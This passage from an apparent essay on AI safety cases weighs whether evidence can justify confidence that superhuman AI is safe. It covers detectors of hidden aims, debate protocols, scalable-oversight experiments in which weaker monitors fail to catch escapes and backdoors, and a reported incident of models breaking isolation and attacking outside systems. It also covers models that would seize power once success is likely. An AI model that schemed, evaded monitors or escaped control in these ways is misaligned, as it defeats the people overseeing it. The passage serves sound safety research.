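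Researchers can measure a detector's miss rate only on cases where they already know the answer. For hidden aims, these are mostly models deliberately trained or instructed to have them. An aim that arose by accident in ordinary training might look different inside the network. The probe studies also relied on access to the model's internals, which, according to Seth and Sankarapu, current rules do not give outside evaluators.

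It is easy to calculate how much this doubt matters. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the detector works on the new model as well as it did on the old ones. In the remaining 10% of cases, it raises alarms no more often for a misaligned model than for an aligned one. Its overall chance of missing misalignment is then

$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.99 \approx 14\%$$

If the detector has a 10% chance of failing completely on the new model, the likelihood ratio falls from 19.8 to about 7, and the probability that the model is misaligned after a clean result is 3.5% instead of 1.2%. Improving the detector in the other 90% of cases would not help much, because even if it caught every misaligned model in those cases, the ratio could not exceed 10. To reach 250, the chance of complete failure would have to be below 0.4%.

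Testing could in principle provide evidence for such a low miss rate. If a detector caught every misaligned model in a set of about 750 independent examples, assessors could conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 0.4% of such models. Copies of one artificial example would not count as independent, because a detector that recognises one copy will probably recognise them all. The examples would also have to resemble the misalignment assessors worry about, and nobody has a collection of naturally misaligned models to compare them with.

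None of this sets a permanent upper limit on the likelihood ratio. Researchers could train detectors on some kinds of hidden aim and test them on very different kinds. If the detectors caught those too, they would be more likely to work on a new model. But the 95% figure alone does not justify a ratio of 19.8 for a model unlike the ones used to measure it.

### Whether only proof gives confidence against an adversary

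Hidden aims raise a more general worry, that only proof can give people confidence in an AI system's safety. Two participants in an online discussion debated this in 2019. One pointed out that people become confident of many things without proof. Travellers, for example, reasonably expect to board their flights, although they have neither proved that their plans will work nor found a method by trial and error. In this participant's view, the best objection comes from computer security, where it seems somewhat true that only a proof gives confidence against an adversary who is looking for weaknesses. The reply was that people might become confident, by means other than proof, that an AI system will not act as an adversary.

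The other participant agreed that confidence does not require proof, but doubted that anyone could explain why these informal methods work. If nobody knows why, people may be wrong to trust them, especially when moving from early AI systems to vastly superhuman ones.

The objection from security is weaker than it sounds, because even defenders who have a proof need evidence that its premises are true, as the rowhammer attack showed. This explains why the certainty thesis doesn't imply the confidence thesis, even for a system that could be hostile. But confidence then depends on whether the system is an adversary, and a hostile system that recognises tests could pass them all.

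People who work on AI safety still have the same disagreement. One argued that aviation and nuclear power are poor models for AI safety cases because engineers in those fields mostly deal with complexity, not with a system that might work against them. Another replied that people are unable to stop AI systems from becoming adversaries because they lack the skill, which research could supply, and that this inability is not inherent in the subject. In the terms used for the confidence thesis, they disagree about whether a known-methods impossibility is also an in-principle one.

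Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists what a developer would have to show. *Scheming* means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend, and Apollo Research concentrates on attempts to subvert the developers' own safeguards. It says that developers must be able to claim all of the following with confidence:

- Training did not reward subversion.
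- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
- People would detect reasoning aimed at subversion.

Only the second claim rests mainly on the kind of test that a model might recognise. Evidence about training helps inform what the assessor believes before testing begins. The ability to detect subversive reasoning supports the claims about tests and internal use, because a company that cannot detect it knows only that it has not noticed an attempt. Apollo Research states these as requirements but does not quantify how confident a developer could become by meeting them.

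### Estimates of how far evidence could lower the probability

In 2025, one alignment researcher published estimates of what developers could achieve. He assumed that within four years companies would build AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. His standard was a total existential risk of at most 0.25% over a company's lifetime, which is stricter than many emergency standards but far looser than the limits for reactors.

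Without evidence about a particular system, he considers scheming reasonably likely. If the system's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models all looked favourable, he could imagine lowering his probability of scheming to about 3%. He sees only about a 15% chance that the evidence will be this favourable. An assessor who starts at 20% would need evidence with a total likelihood ratio of about eight to reach 3%.

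By his calculation, getting from 3% to 0.25% would then require a further reduction by a factor of about 13. One possible way to achieve some of this is *AI control*, which means safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if the system were scheming. He thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that control cannot provide a tenfold improvement without a crippling cost to the company, and about a 25% chance that it cannot provide a fourfold one. A tenfold reduction from 3% would still leave 0.3%, slightly above his limit.

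He doubts that breakthroughs will close the gap in four years. He thinks fully reverse-engineering a large model in that time is possible but very unlikely. Simpler internal methods might work, but this would be hard to confirm because researchers would struggle to create test cases that resemble real scheming. On optimistic assumptions, earlier AI systems could speed up the research enough to add about six years' worth of progress. But most of that progress would come from systems so powerful that developers would need to show the systems were not sabotaging the work.

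He concludes that companies have less than a 20% chance of making a safety case that meets his standard, partly because he thinks such a case would also have to show that the most capable governments could not steal the model. He does not conclude that the system would probably cause a disaster. He points out that someone can think a system has an 80% chance of being safe and still have no way of finding out whether it is.

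These are one person's judgements, and most are not based on direct measurements. Someone with a lower initial probability of scheming, or more confidence in control, could reach 0.25% with the same evidence. Still, his estimates show how large the gap may be between encouraging evidence and evidence that meets a strict limit. He considers a safety case for a 5% risk more achievable, although still difficult. His estimates also depend on the deadline, because he expects much faster progress on safety once AI systems can do nearly all of the research themselves.

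## Whether a less capable assessor can justify confidence

Somebody has to interpret the results of tests and detectors, and the people who assess a superhuman AI system are less capable than the system itself. Some people think this alone puts justified confidence out of reach. Their argument has two premises:

1. To be justifiably confident that a system is safe, an assessor must understand what it will do.
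2. A less capable assessor cannot predict what a more capable system will do.

If both are true, nobody can be justifiably confident that a superhuman system is safe. Hunt and Yampolskiy argue along these lines that controlling a superintelligence requires people to explain its choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. They think nobody could predict its specific actions, even with full knowledge of its goals, because that would take equal intelligence. Without explanations or predictions, they add, people cannot verify their conclusions about its plans.

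If the argument is sound, it establishes the in-principle version of the confidence thesis.

### Predicting moves and predicting results

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, came across an early version of the second premise. He recalled proposing a story about a superhumanly intelligent person to the editor John Campbell, who replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. An author would have to be as intelligent as such a character to know exactly what the character would do.

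Yudkowsky accepts that a less capable assessor cannot predict a more capable system's actions, but he pointed out in 2008 that this limit doesn't extend to results. Someone watching a chess program play a much weaker human cannot predict the program's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the program. The spectator can still be confident that the program will win.

The spectator expects the program to win because of what it aims for and how good it is at getting it. This confidence doesn't come from guesses about individual moves. Suppose the spectator gives every legal move a well-calibrated probability, so that moves given a 10% probability occur 10% of the time. A player who picked moves at random with those probabilities would play badly and probably lose.

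Chess ratings put a number on this. Under the Elo system, a player rated $\Delta$ points above an opponent has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

where a draw counts as half a win. The expected score is about 91% for a gap of 400 points and 99% for a gap of 800. As the gap widens, the stronger player's moves become harder to predict and the result becomes easier.

The argument therefore relies on two meanings of "what it will do". A less capable assessor probably can't predict a system's particular actions. But to judge whether the risk is within a limit, the assessor only needs to know how likely the system is to cause the harm.

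### What the chess spectator knows

The chess example is less reassuring than it looks, because the spectator's confidence depends on a long record and a known goal. A chess rating summarises many games played under the same rules, but the first AI system of a new kind has no comparable record.

The program's goal matters even more. In one variant of chess, the winner is the first player to lose all their pieces. A spectator who thinks there is a 10% chance that the designers built the program for that variant can't be much more than 90% confident that it will win an ordinary game. A higher rating doesn't help, because a stronger program would also be better at losing its pieces. Similarly, if an AI system has harmful aims, its capability is a reason to expect harm. Yudkowsky has used the chess example to argue that a hostile superintelligence would defeat people in ways nobody could foresee.

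An assessor can also know what result a system will reach without knowing what it will do on the way. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict the turns but expects to arrive, and still doesn't know whether the friend will obey the speed limit. The rules of chess confine a program's side effects to the board, but an AI system that acts in the world has no such limit.

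These objections show that capability alone gives no grounds for confidence in safety, but they don't make the original argument sound. People can gather evidence about a system's aims and record without being as intelligent as the system. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play chess as well as it did. They still had good reason to expect it to look for winning moves, because they had written the rules it used to search and score positions. Developers of large language models don't write the models' aims this way, so they need other evidence, and the available detectors of hidden aims are still hard to validate.

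### Why checking can be easier than producing

Hunt and Yampolskiy's last step, from being unable to predict to being unable to verify, also does not hold in general. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, illustrate this with the problem of deciding whether any setting of a logical formula's true-or-false variables makes the formula true. With 300 variables there are more than $10^{90}$ settings, far too many to try. If an AI system finds one that works, a person can substitute it into the formula and confirm the answer in minutes, without knowing how the system found it.

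Safety claims often state that *no* input makes the system misbehave, and no single example can establish that. But since the 1980s computer scientists have known ways for a weak checker to verify some claims of this kind by questioning a much more powerful *prover*, a procedure called an interactive proof.

In the usual illustration, a colour-blind person has a friend who says that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. The colour-blind person shows the friend one ball in each hand, puts them behind their back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. They then show the balls again and ask whether the balls were swapped. The friend always answers correctly if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and so is right half the time.

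After 20 correct answers, the likelihood ratio in favour of different colours is $2^{20}$, or about a million, which is enough to take someone from even odds to 99.9999% confidence. The colour-blind person reaches this confidence without seeing the difference or trusting the friend. The friend's intelligence doesn't matter either, as long as the friend can't see the swap or the coin.

In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes many problems that a weak checker almost certainly could not solve alone. A less capable assessor can therefore sometimes verify the claims of a more capable system. But interactive proofs require a precise claim, and "this AI system will not cause a catastrophe" is not yet precise.

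### The machine-checked proofs of 2026

People have recently checked mathematical work they could not have produced. In November 2026, OpenAI proved how many operations are needed to compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. In the standard theoretical model, $N$ samples need about $N\sqrt{\log N}$ operations, fewer than the $N\log N$ that the usual method takes.

The proof came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes how a blogger rebuilt and rechecked the formal proof within a day. The build took about four hours on one Apple computer. The blogger found no unfinished steps or hidden assumptions, and the checker rejected a version of the theorem with a deliberately wrong exponent. None of this required the blogger to follow the reasoning in the 41-page paper.

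A proof's validity doesn't depend on whether experts expected its result. OpenAI proved at the same time that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work of multiplying large tables of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that over the decades he often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that it was 2. This proof also has a Lean version.

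A valid proof can prove the wrong theorem. OpenAI also proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as well-defined mathematics. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) consider checking the formal proof the easy part of such a problem, because a computer can do it. They write that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed.

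Safety lacks the agreed formal statement that made these checks possible. For the Fourier transform, a few short definitions specify what counts as an operation and what the circuit must compute. The first formal statement for Yang–Mills theory fell short even though physicists had decades of shared understanding to draw on. A formal statement that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe would have to define catastrophe and describe the people and machines that the system could affect. If it left out some kind of harm, a flawless proof would not cover that harm. The proof would also depend on assumptions about the physical world, as the rowhammer attack illustrates.

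Formal proofs can still support parts of a safety case. People can state precisely what a program that controls access to a network should do, and an AI system could write both the program and a proof, which a computer can check, that the program does it. The assessor would need other ways to judge the claims that nobody can formalise.

### Debate with a human judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way to extend interactive proofs to claims that rest on human judgement. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which has won. Each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case, so the dispute narrows to something simple enough for the person to judge.

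Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI system that writes a long and complex change to a program. A second system claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it, and the second disputes a single step, which calls a software library. They end up disagreeing only about which version of the library is in use, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the program.

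If the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge never errs, debate works for every problem in PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how many bits of a debate transcript a judge must inspect to reach the right answer, and finds that few are enough even for complex tasks.

Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest one can exploit. Suppose a debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest one cannot tell which. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it also arose in early experiments on debate.

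Prover-estimator debate spares the honest debater from having to find the flaw:

1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns a probability to each subclaim.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and predicts whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Apart from a small reward for agreeing with the estimator's first estimate, the prover gains only by correctly predicting the estimator's errors. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither system knows which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't tell which of these probabilities is badly wrong, so it can gain almost nothing from the obfuscation.

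Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, using computing power comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can win only if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims change the conclusion only slightly. A prover with an unstable argument loses even if the argument is correct, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting.

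Both results treat the person's judgement of the final, simple questions as the truth. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a prover that training has made honest on nearly all of them could still be wrong on the few that matter most. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability, and three of its authors later found and corrected it.

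### How sensitive an argument can be

A newer protocol gives a guarantee for each individual question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes two debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice claims that most published papers in a field support some conclusion, and says that two thirds do. If at most half do, she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick a paper at random from her two thirds, and has at least a one in four chance of picking a misdescribed one. Sixteen independent picks would all miss only about 1% of the time.

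Now suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion. A single mistake could reverse the majority, and checking one of those 50 at random might have only a one in 50 chance of finding it. Under this protocol, Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice then loses.

Let $\rho$ be the sensitivity of the argument, which is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If a debate passes through $d$ levels of subclaims, Bob's chance of reaching a flaw is at least

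$$\rho^{-d}$$

With a sensitivity of 4 and five levels, one debate has a one in 1,024 chance of exposing a false claim, so the assessor would need about 3,100 debates to have a 95% chance of exposing it. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking all of them down to the fifth level would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human verdicts but no information about how people reach them. This limit could affect many safety cases. When every component of an argument has to be true, as in Barrett and colleagues' seven-component example, one error overturns the conclusion. The sensitivity then equals the number of components, and sampling them saves no work over checking them all. Separate lines of argument for the same conclusion reduce the sensitivity, which is another reason to want them.

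The judge's mistakes are a further problem. Lechner and colleagues distinguish between checking a finished model's answer and training a model to answer correctly, and find that errors do more damage in training through debate than in standard forms of learning. In standard learning, a learner given $k$ wrong labels eventually makes little more than $k$ extra mistakes. For debate, they construct cases in which the best learner makes $d$ mistakes if the judge is perfect, but a number proportional to $d \times k$ if the judge errs $k$ times. In such a case, ignoring constant factors, a learner with $d=20$ could be wrong in about 20% of rounds if the judge errs in 1% of them.

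Winning honestly doesn't rule out every harmful aim either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater could follow all the rules and still use the transcript to disclose information it shouldn't. A much more capable system might also persuade the judge of something false, which would undermine any confidence based on listening to it.

### How well weaker overseers do in experiments

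Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the gap in capability. Language models played four games in which one side, the "Guard", tries to stop or expose the other, the "Houdini". Engels and colleagues measured each model's general capability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, which is based on people's comparisons of models' answers. They then fitted curves relating general capability to skill on each side of each game.

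They used these curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher. A gap that size means people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing both | 51.7% |
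| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who chose at random would be right half the time in debate, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games, so debate's higher success rate may overstate its advantage. Success generally falls further as the capability gap grows.

The games differ in who benefits from more capability. In Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers did better, while more capable opponents gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained much more than overseers because they were more likely to write backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better.

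The estimates already allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about towers of supervisors rules out only infallible chains, so the reliability of a fallible chain has to be measured. A longer chain has more chances to fail because every step has to succeed.

These results come from simple games and from models available by early 2025 that researchers had instructed to deceive. They are poor estimates of how often a real superhuman system would escape oversight, but they show that having a weaker model watch a stronger one can easily fail.

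Newer experiments suggest that the size of the capability gap is not the most important factor. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a weaker model judged whether a stronger model's solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles were correct. Some judges received only the solver's defence of its answer, while others also received a critic's arguments. The score in the last column weights recognising correct and incorrect answers equally.

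| Task | Stronger model (problems solved) | Judge (problems solved) | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points |
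| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |

The critic helped in both pairs with the widest gaps. Elasky and colleagues found that it helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs that gained nothing, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The experiment also didn't test a strategic liar, because both debaters argued only for positions they held.

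Weak judges may do better when stronger models cooperate than when they compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two stronger models that disagreed on expert-level questions to find the crux of their disagreement and change their answers if persuaded. Judges reached 62.1% accuracy, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. One of the two rival answers was correct, so judges did no better after standard debate than they would have by guessing.

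Even a verdict with a 62.1% chance of being correct is weak evidence. If errors are equally common in both directions, its likelihood ratio is about 1.6. An assessor who starts at even odds would need six such verdicts, all in agreement and with independent errors, to reach 95% confidence, and judges who read the same arguments will often make the same mistakes. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advising models are generally reliable, and accept that both methods are vulnerable to a dishonest model.

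Formal checking made more difference to weak judges. In *FormalJudge* (2026), ordinary AI judges became less accurate at detecting deception as the agents they judged grew larger. When the judge only extracted simple facts from the record and a logic program worked out what followed from them, accuracy stayed above 90% for agents of every size tested, even when a judge with 7 billion parameters assessed agents with 72 billion. Somebody must still specify what counts as deception, so the method works best where people can do that precisely.

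### A gap in methods or a limit in principle

Most of this evidence points to a gap in present methods. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports a particularly clear case. Nine language models acted as safety monitors on a task whose best achievable detection rate was known. When the evidence was strongest, they fell 39.1 percentage points short of that rate on average. More capable models did not do detectably better, although a sample of nine could reveal only a large effect. A 20-line program achieved the best possible rate. The models themselves got 99.7% to 100% right once the researchers told them what to compare, so they had the ability to do the task but had not identified the right comparison on their own.

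Being less capable therefore does not by itself rule out justified confidence. To support the in-principle version of the confidence thesis, someone would have to show that the particular claims in a safety case for superhuman AI cannot be checked by any method. That might be true if nobody could state the claims precisely, if every argument for them was too sensitive to small errors, or if people made systematic mistakes even about the simplest subclaims. The theorems about debate establish none of these conditions. Lechner and colleagues also doubt that superhuman AI will differ from people mainly in raw computing power, since no physical computer is likely to solve the hardest cases of such problems. They expect its advantage to come largely from knowing facts about the world that people have not learned. Interactive proofs help less with such facts, because the checker may need observations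 as well as logic.

The known-methods version is much easier to defend when the risk limit is strict. An overseer that is right 99.7% of the time in both directions provides a likelihood ratio of about 330, far below the million or so that a very strict limit on extinction risk can require. The 99.7% figure also comes from a narrow task with known answers. Researchers cannot directly measure the error rate on questions that no person can answer, which is also a problem for detectors of hidden aims.

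## Whether evidence from weaker systems carries over to the first dangerous one

Researchers can test detectors, debates and overseers only on AI systems that are safe enough to experiment on. Any confidence about a system that could overpower people therefore depends on whether the results of those tests carry over to it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers should not expect the results to carry over. Their argument could support the confidence thesis even though they don't demand proof of safety, because it concerns how much the available evidence is worth.

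### The argument from the first attempt

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), an earlier list of reasons to expect disaster, already included the claim that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. He and Soares explain the idea more fully in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Before" is the period in which no AI system is powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist people's attempts to change its aims. "After" begins when some system, or group of systems, could kill everyone if it preferred to. The argument runs as follows:

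1. Developers can safely test their methods only on systems that are too weak to take over.
2. The first system able to take over will differ from those systems in ways that affect whether the methods work.
3. If the methods fail on that system, nobody will be able to correct the failure.
4. Therefore, success with earlier systems gives little confidence about the first dangerous one.

Premises 1 and 3 are nearly true by definition. Testing a system that could take over is unsafe if the methods might fail, and people who have lost control cannot try again. The claim that such a system will exist is a forecast. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) discusses the first point, "if there is one", at which AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to overpower humanity. Most of the dispute is about premise 2, which is an empirical claim.

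Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evidence from weaker AIs may not carry over to the first dangerous one. They compare testing a weaker AI to making a colleague, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country. The townspeople can still stop Bob and deny him the job, so he has a reason to behave well that he would lose as a real dictator.

Developers could try to trick a weaker AI into believing that it has a chance to take over. But an AI that falls for this is less capable than the ones they are worried about, and an AI that has only been told about a weapon is in a different position from one that has built it and understands it in detail. Developers could also use a theory of how the AI thinks to predict what it would do with a real chance. But nobody could have tested that theory on an AI that had such a chance, and it might not apply to successors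 that the AI designs.

Suppose a system would seize power only if it could succeed. Until it can, it behaves just like an aligned system, so its good behaviour has a likelihood ratio of one and is no evidence of whether it is aligned. This is a harder form of the evaluation awareness problem. Testers can remove many of the signs that distinguish a test from ordinary use, but this system's behaviour depends on a real ability to take over, which testers cannot safely provide and may be unable to fake.

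This shows only that the evidence could be worthless. In the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, one participant pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Every product is eventually used in conditions that differ from its tests. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that a real chance for an AI to take over is a difference that matters. Another participant admitted having little more than a strong intuition that it is.

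### When engineers can extrapolate

Let $t$ be the probability that methods that work on weaker systems also work on the first dangerous one. Let $r$ be the risk of catastrophe if they do and $q$ the risk if they don't. Then

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = t\,r + (1-t)\,q$$

This has the same form as Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments. If $r$ is one in a million and $q$ is 50%, the total stays below 1% only if $t$ is above about 98%. More tests on weak systems might reduce $r$ further, but that would make almost no difference to the total.

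A developer could cite its methods' success in carrying over to every new generation so far as evidence for a high $t$. By the formula for a development method's track record, 48 successes out of 48 would give a 98% chance of another. This calculation assumes that the step to the first dangerous system is just like the earlier ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

Engineers in other fields can often rely on continuous behaviour, safety margins and small changes between products. AI developers can use margins for some risks, for example by testing a model with more tools and weaker safeguards than it will have in use. But testing for a takeover this way would give the system a better chance of succeeding than it would have in use, so the test is safe only while that chance is negligible.

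Changes between AI generations aren't reliably small either. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models within several families and found that safety generally rose with size, though the gains shrank beyond about four billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training). The training methods used in the later stages mattered more than size. A change in training may therefore be a large change even if the model's size stays the same.

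*Sharp Left Turn discourse* describes a bigger possible break, in which someone starts a new training run with a better learning algorithm and gets a system unlike its predecessors. Barak accepts that superintelligence might require a completely different approach, but he thinks this should lead people to expect it later and to consider the present approach less risky. He may be right, but that wouldn't make today's evidence any more relevant to the new kind of system.

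### Smooth trends and sudden changes

The error that language models make in predicting text falls smoothly as their size, data and computing power grow, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, notes that no comparable law exists for alignment and proposes a way to look for one. For each type of risk, it measures how much effort developers need to bring bad behaviour below a fixed rate. If $N$ is the size of the model, the hypothesis is that this burden follows

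$$B(N) = a\,N^{\alpha}$$

An exponent $\alpha$ below one means that the burden grows more slowly than the model, so it takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows in proportion to size. Above one, the burden eventually exceeds any such budget. Canale's estimates, with effort measured in computing power, are:

| Behaviour to correct | Largest model | Exponent | Effort when size grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
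| Text classifiers fooled by attacks | 2.6 billion parameters | 0.60 | about 4 times as much |
| False answers | 72 billion | −0.05 | about 10% less |
| Risky stated preferences, such as seeking power | 72 billion | 0.48 | about 3 times as much |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's view) | 72 billion | 0.89 | about 8 times as much |

These results are fairly encouraging, but the estimate for sycophancy is too uncertain to show whether the exponent is below one. For false answers and risky preferences, the exponent rose towards one among the larger models. Canale proves that fits on small models underestimate later growth when the burden is a sum of parts that follow different power laws.

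For example, suppose 99 units of a burden grow as $N^{0.5}$ and one unit grows as $N^{1.5}$. Over a tenfold increase in size, the total appears to grow as about $N^{0.54}$. Extending that trend over another thousandfold increase underestimates the total by a factor of about 70, because the faster-growing part, at first too small to notice, comes to make up most of the burden. Canale does not say which pattern current frontier models follow.

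Studies of other behaviours disagree about whether trends with scale are smooth. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that evaluation awareness increased regularly with size across 15 models of up to 70 billion parameters, though it excluded the Qwen family because of anomalous patterns. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) compared models within families, scoring how well a probe could tell tests from ordinary use by a model's internal states, where 0.5 is chance. As the models grew, the score in Qwen 2.5 rose from 0.71 to 0.79, fell to 0.69 and then partly recovered. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.76 to 0.59.

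The evidence on reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the intended task, is also mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) compared programming agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden ones. The gap shrank steadily in more capable models but never disappeared. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) instead found a threshold in its programming environment, where visible hacking appeared only in models that also showed measurable signs of being able to model the grader.

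Larger models can be safer or less safe than smaller ones, depending on the model family and generation. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that the larger Gemini 2.5 model was more sycophantic than the smaller one, scoring 1.94 against 1.71, but in the next generation the larger models scored slightly better. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested whether agents would break safety rules to meet a performance target. In OpenAI's gpt-oss family, the smaller model was safe and the larger one was not in 12.5% of cases. In the Qwen3.6 family, the larger model was safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one failed, and worse in only 1.2%.

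A smooth improvement in safety scores can also come mainly from greater competence rather than greater caution. A developer who extrapolated from the scores alone would miss the difference. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models that planned tasks for robots and found that larger ones produced more safe plans, mainly because more of their plans worked. Their awareness of danger improved only about a sixth as fast as their planning ability.

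A developer therefore can't assume that a safety trend will continue into the next generation, even for behaviour that is easy to measure. This makes premise 2 more plausible but doesn't establish it, because these experiments compare models of different sizes, none of which had a real chance to take over.

Behaviour can also change suddenly while capability grows smoothly. Suppose a system would try to take over only if its chance of success were at least 90%, and that chance is 5% for the first model and rises by five percentage points with each new one. No model would try until the eighteenth, which would have a 90% chance.

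### What the system is and where it may operate

Engineers usually limit what they claim so that they don't have to extrapolate to every possible situation. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that they first draw a *system boundary* between the system and its environment. If the boundary is too small, the safety case leaves out risks the designer is responsible for, and if it is too large, the designer has to address risks that nobody on the project can control.

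They then specify an *operational design domain*, the environmental conditions in which the system has to be safe. A driverless car's domain might cover certain streets, speeds and weather. The safety case doesn't cover snowstorms if the domain excludes snow, and it usually assumes that people use the system as intended.

Austin Long, a doctoral student who works with safety engineers at the University of York, argues that it is unclear how to apply these methods to advanced AI, or whether they would work. Anyone who tries soon meets unsolved scientific problems, which he identifies with the questions of *agent foundations*, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason and pursue goals.

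An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows why the boundary is hard to draw. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, its models got around the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

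*Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* (Autio, 2026) describes how the models turned an internal software server into a message board and shared discoveries between runs that were supposed to be independent. Autio asks whether the agent was the trained network, one running copy, the copy with its tools and memory, or the whole communicating group. A safety case that covered only single copies would have left out what they could do together. Redrawing the boundary around the group would fix that omission, but assessors would have to anticipate such groups before they formed.

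The incident raises a similar difficulty for the operating domain. A self-driving car can stray outside its domain, but a capable agent can also change the conditions it operates in by getting passwords, tools or help from other agents. A safety case that assumes the agent will stay within its domain therefore has to show that it can't or won't leave. Showing that it won't leave requires evidence about the agent's aims, which are the hardest thing to assess.

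A general assistant's operating domain is also harder to specify than a car's. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) recommends defining operating domains for AI of all kinds and observes that most assessments examine a system's general properties without one. Even vehicles have no standard method for assuring a "generic" type in every domain. This suggests narrowing the claim, as *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) does by tying confidence to a specific role, such as giving advice, under stated assumptions.

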